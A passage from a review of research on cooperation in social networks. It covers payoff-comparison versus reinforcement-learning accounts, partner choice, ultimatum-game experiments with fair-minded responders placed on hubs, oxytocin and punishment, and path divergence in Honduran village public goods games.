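The last figure, for players who aspire to an income midway between P and R, is close to the levels in the experiments. Cimini and Sánchez conclude that the network generally has no effect under rules that ignore neighbours' payoffs, and that researchers should stop using payoff comparison to model people.

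That goes too far on both counts. In most of the networks they simulated, each player had many neighbours, whereas players had few in the one experiment where fixed neighbours helped. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, simulated players learn from their own earnings on networks where everyone has two neighbours. With b/c = 6, they cooperate more when their neighbours are fixed than when their neighbours change, as Rand's students did. With b/c = 2 there is no such difference. Szilagyi's reward-learners likewise cooperated more on a grid than in a population where everyone met everyone. When players have few neighbours, two adjacent cooperators provide a large part of each other's income, and a player can learn to keep cooperating from that alone. So a network can help players cooperate even if they don't look at anyone else's earnings, and Rand's results don't establish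 that people look at them.

In the experiments so far, people also had to treat all their neighbours alike, so nobody could respond to one defector without punishing the other neighbours too. According to *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018), experimenters have found that cooperation on fixed networks rises when people can choose separately for each neighbour. The group game then becomes a set of two-person games in which a player can repay each partner individually.

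Rand and colleagues note that, in several earlier experiments, cooperation also rose when people could change partners. *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games* (2025) describes a typical game. Six people start with 500 units each and five random links between them. A cooperator pays 50 units per neighbour and gives each neighbour 100, and players can cut links or form new ones after seeing what others did. Defectors can lose partners, which gives everybody a reason to cooperate that a fixed network doesn't provide.

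### Fair-minded people on hubs

In the Spanish schools, people were placed on the hubs at random. Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, instead assigned people to hubs based on their earlier behaviour. They used the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

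In each group, 24 proposers and 24 responders first played 30 rounds with changing partners. Each proposer made one offer to four responders, and each responder set one minimum acceptable offer. Han and colleagues labelled the six responders with the highest minimums "leaders". All 48 people then played on a fixed network in which every proposer had four responders. In one version, every responder also had four proposers. In the other two, six central responders had seven proposers each and the other 18 had three each. The leaders held the six central positions in one of these two versions and ordinary positions in the other.

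Offers were highest when leaders held the central positions, averaging 47.9 per cent of the money in the last ten rounds, and lowest on the network without hubs. More than 90 per cent of proposers offered close to the amount that would have earned them most, given the minimums they had just faced. A leader who kept refusing low offers made it profitable for seven proposers to offer more. Other responders to those proposers could then raise their own minimums without losing income.

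The three versions together had only six groups, so the evidence comes from few independent cases. Han and colleagues added a fourth version in which the network was fixed from the beginning. Offers averaged 46.9 per cent on the network without hubs and 49.5 per cent after the leaders moved to hubs. The increase was small because offers were already close to an equal split, and some of it may have come from practice.

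The result doesn't carry over directly to a prisoner's dilemma. Proposers made fair offers because low ones cost them money, but a hub who always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma gives self-interested neighbours no such reason to cooperate. Suri and Watts's planted players also always cooperated, though they had no more links than others, and they influenced only their direct neighbours.

Han and colleagues argue that their result should also hold for dilemmas in which players can pay to punish defectors, and there is some evidence for this. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven evolutionary game models for the spread of fairness and cooperation*, modelled an earlier experiment with 12 players, three of whom had eight neighbours while the rest had four. After each round of a prisoner's dilemma, players could pay to reduce the earnings of neighbours who had defected. Researchers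 gave the three central players either a placebo or oxytocin, a hormone that affects social behaviour. Oxytocin increased cooperation across the whole network. Li and colleagues' explanation is that it strengthened the central players' dislike of unequal outcomes, which made them more willing to punish. In a trust game without punishment, the hormone's effect stayed local. But if defectors can expect to lose more through punishment than they save by defecting, cooperating earns more and the full game is no longer a strict dilemma. Hubs help in this case because their punishment reaches more people.

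### Curved payoffs and lasting differences between groups

In all the prisoner's dilemma and public goods experiments on networks described here, each additional cooperator adds the same amount to a player's payoff, so they don't test the theory's predictions about synergy, discounting and thresholds on networks. A threshold game would be especially informative, because people who respond to how many neighbours cooperated might keep providing a threshold good once enough of them contribute, while in a linear game each of them always has a reason to stop.

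*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports public goods experiments with 2,591 people in separate groups across 134 Honduran villages. Some groups settled into lasting cooperation and others into lasting free riding, which is a reason to expect more than one stable outcome. A stag hunt would produce this pattern, but so could a linear game among people who match what others give, because each group tends to stay near its starting level of giving. Only an experiment that changes the payoff curve while keeping the people and the links the same could distinguish these explanations.
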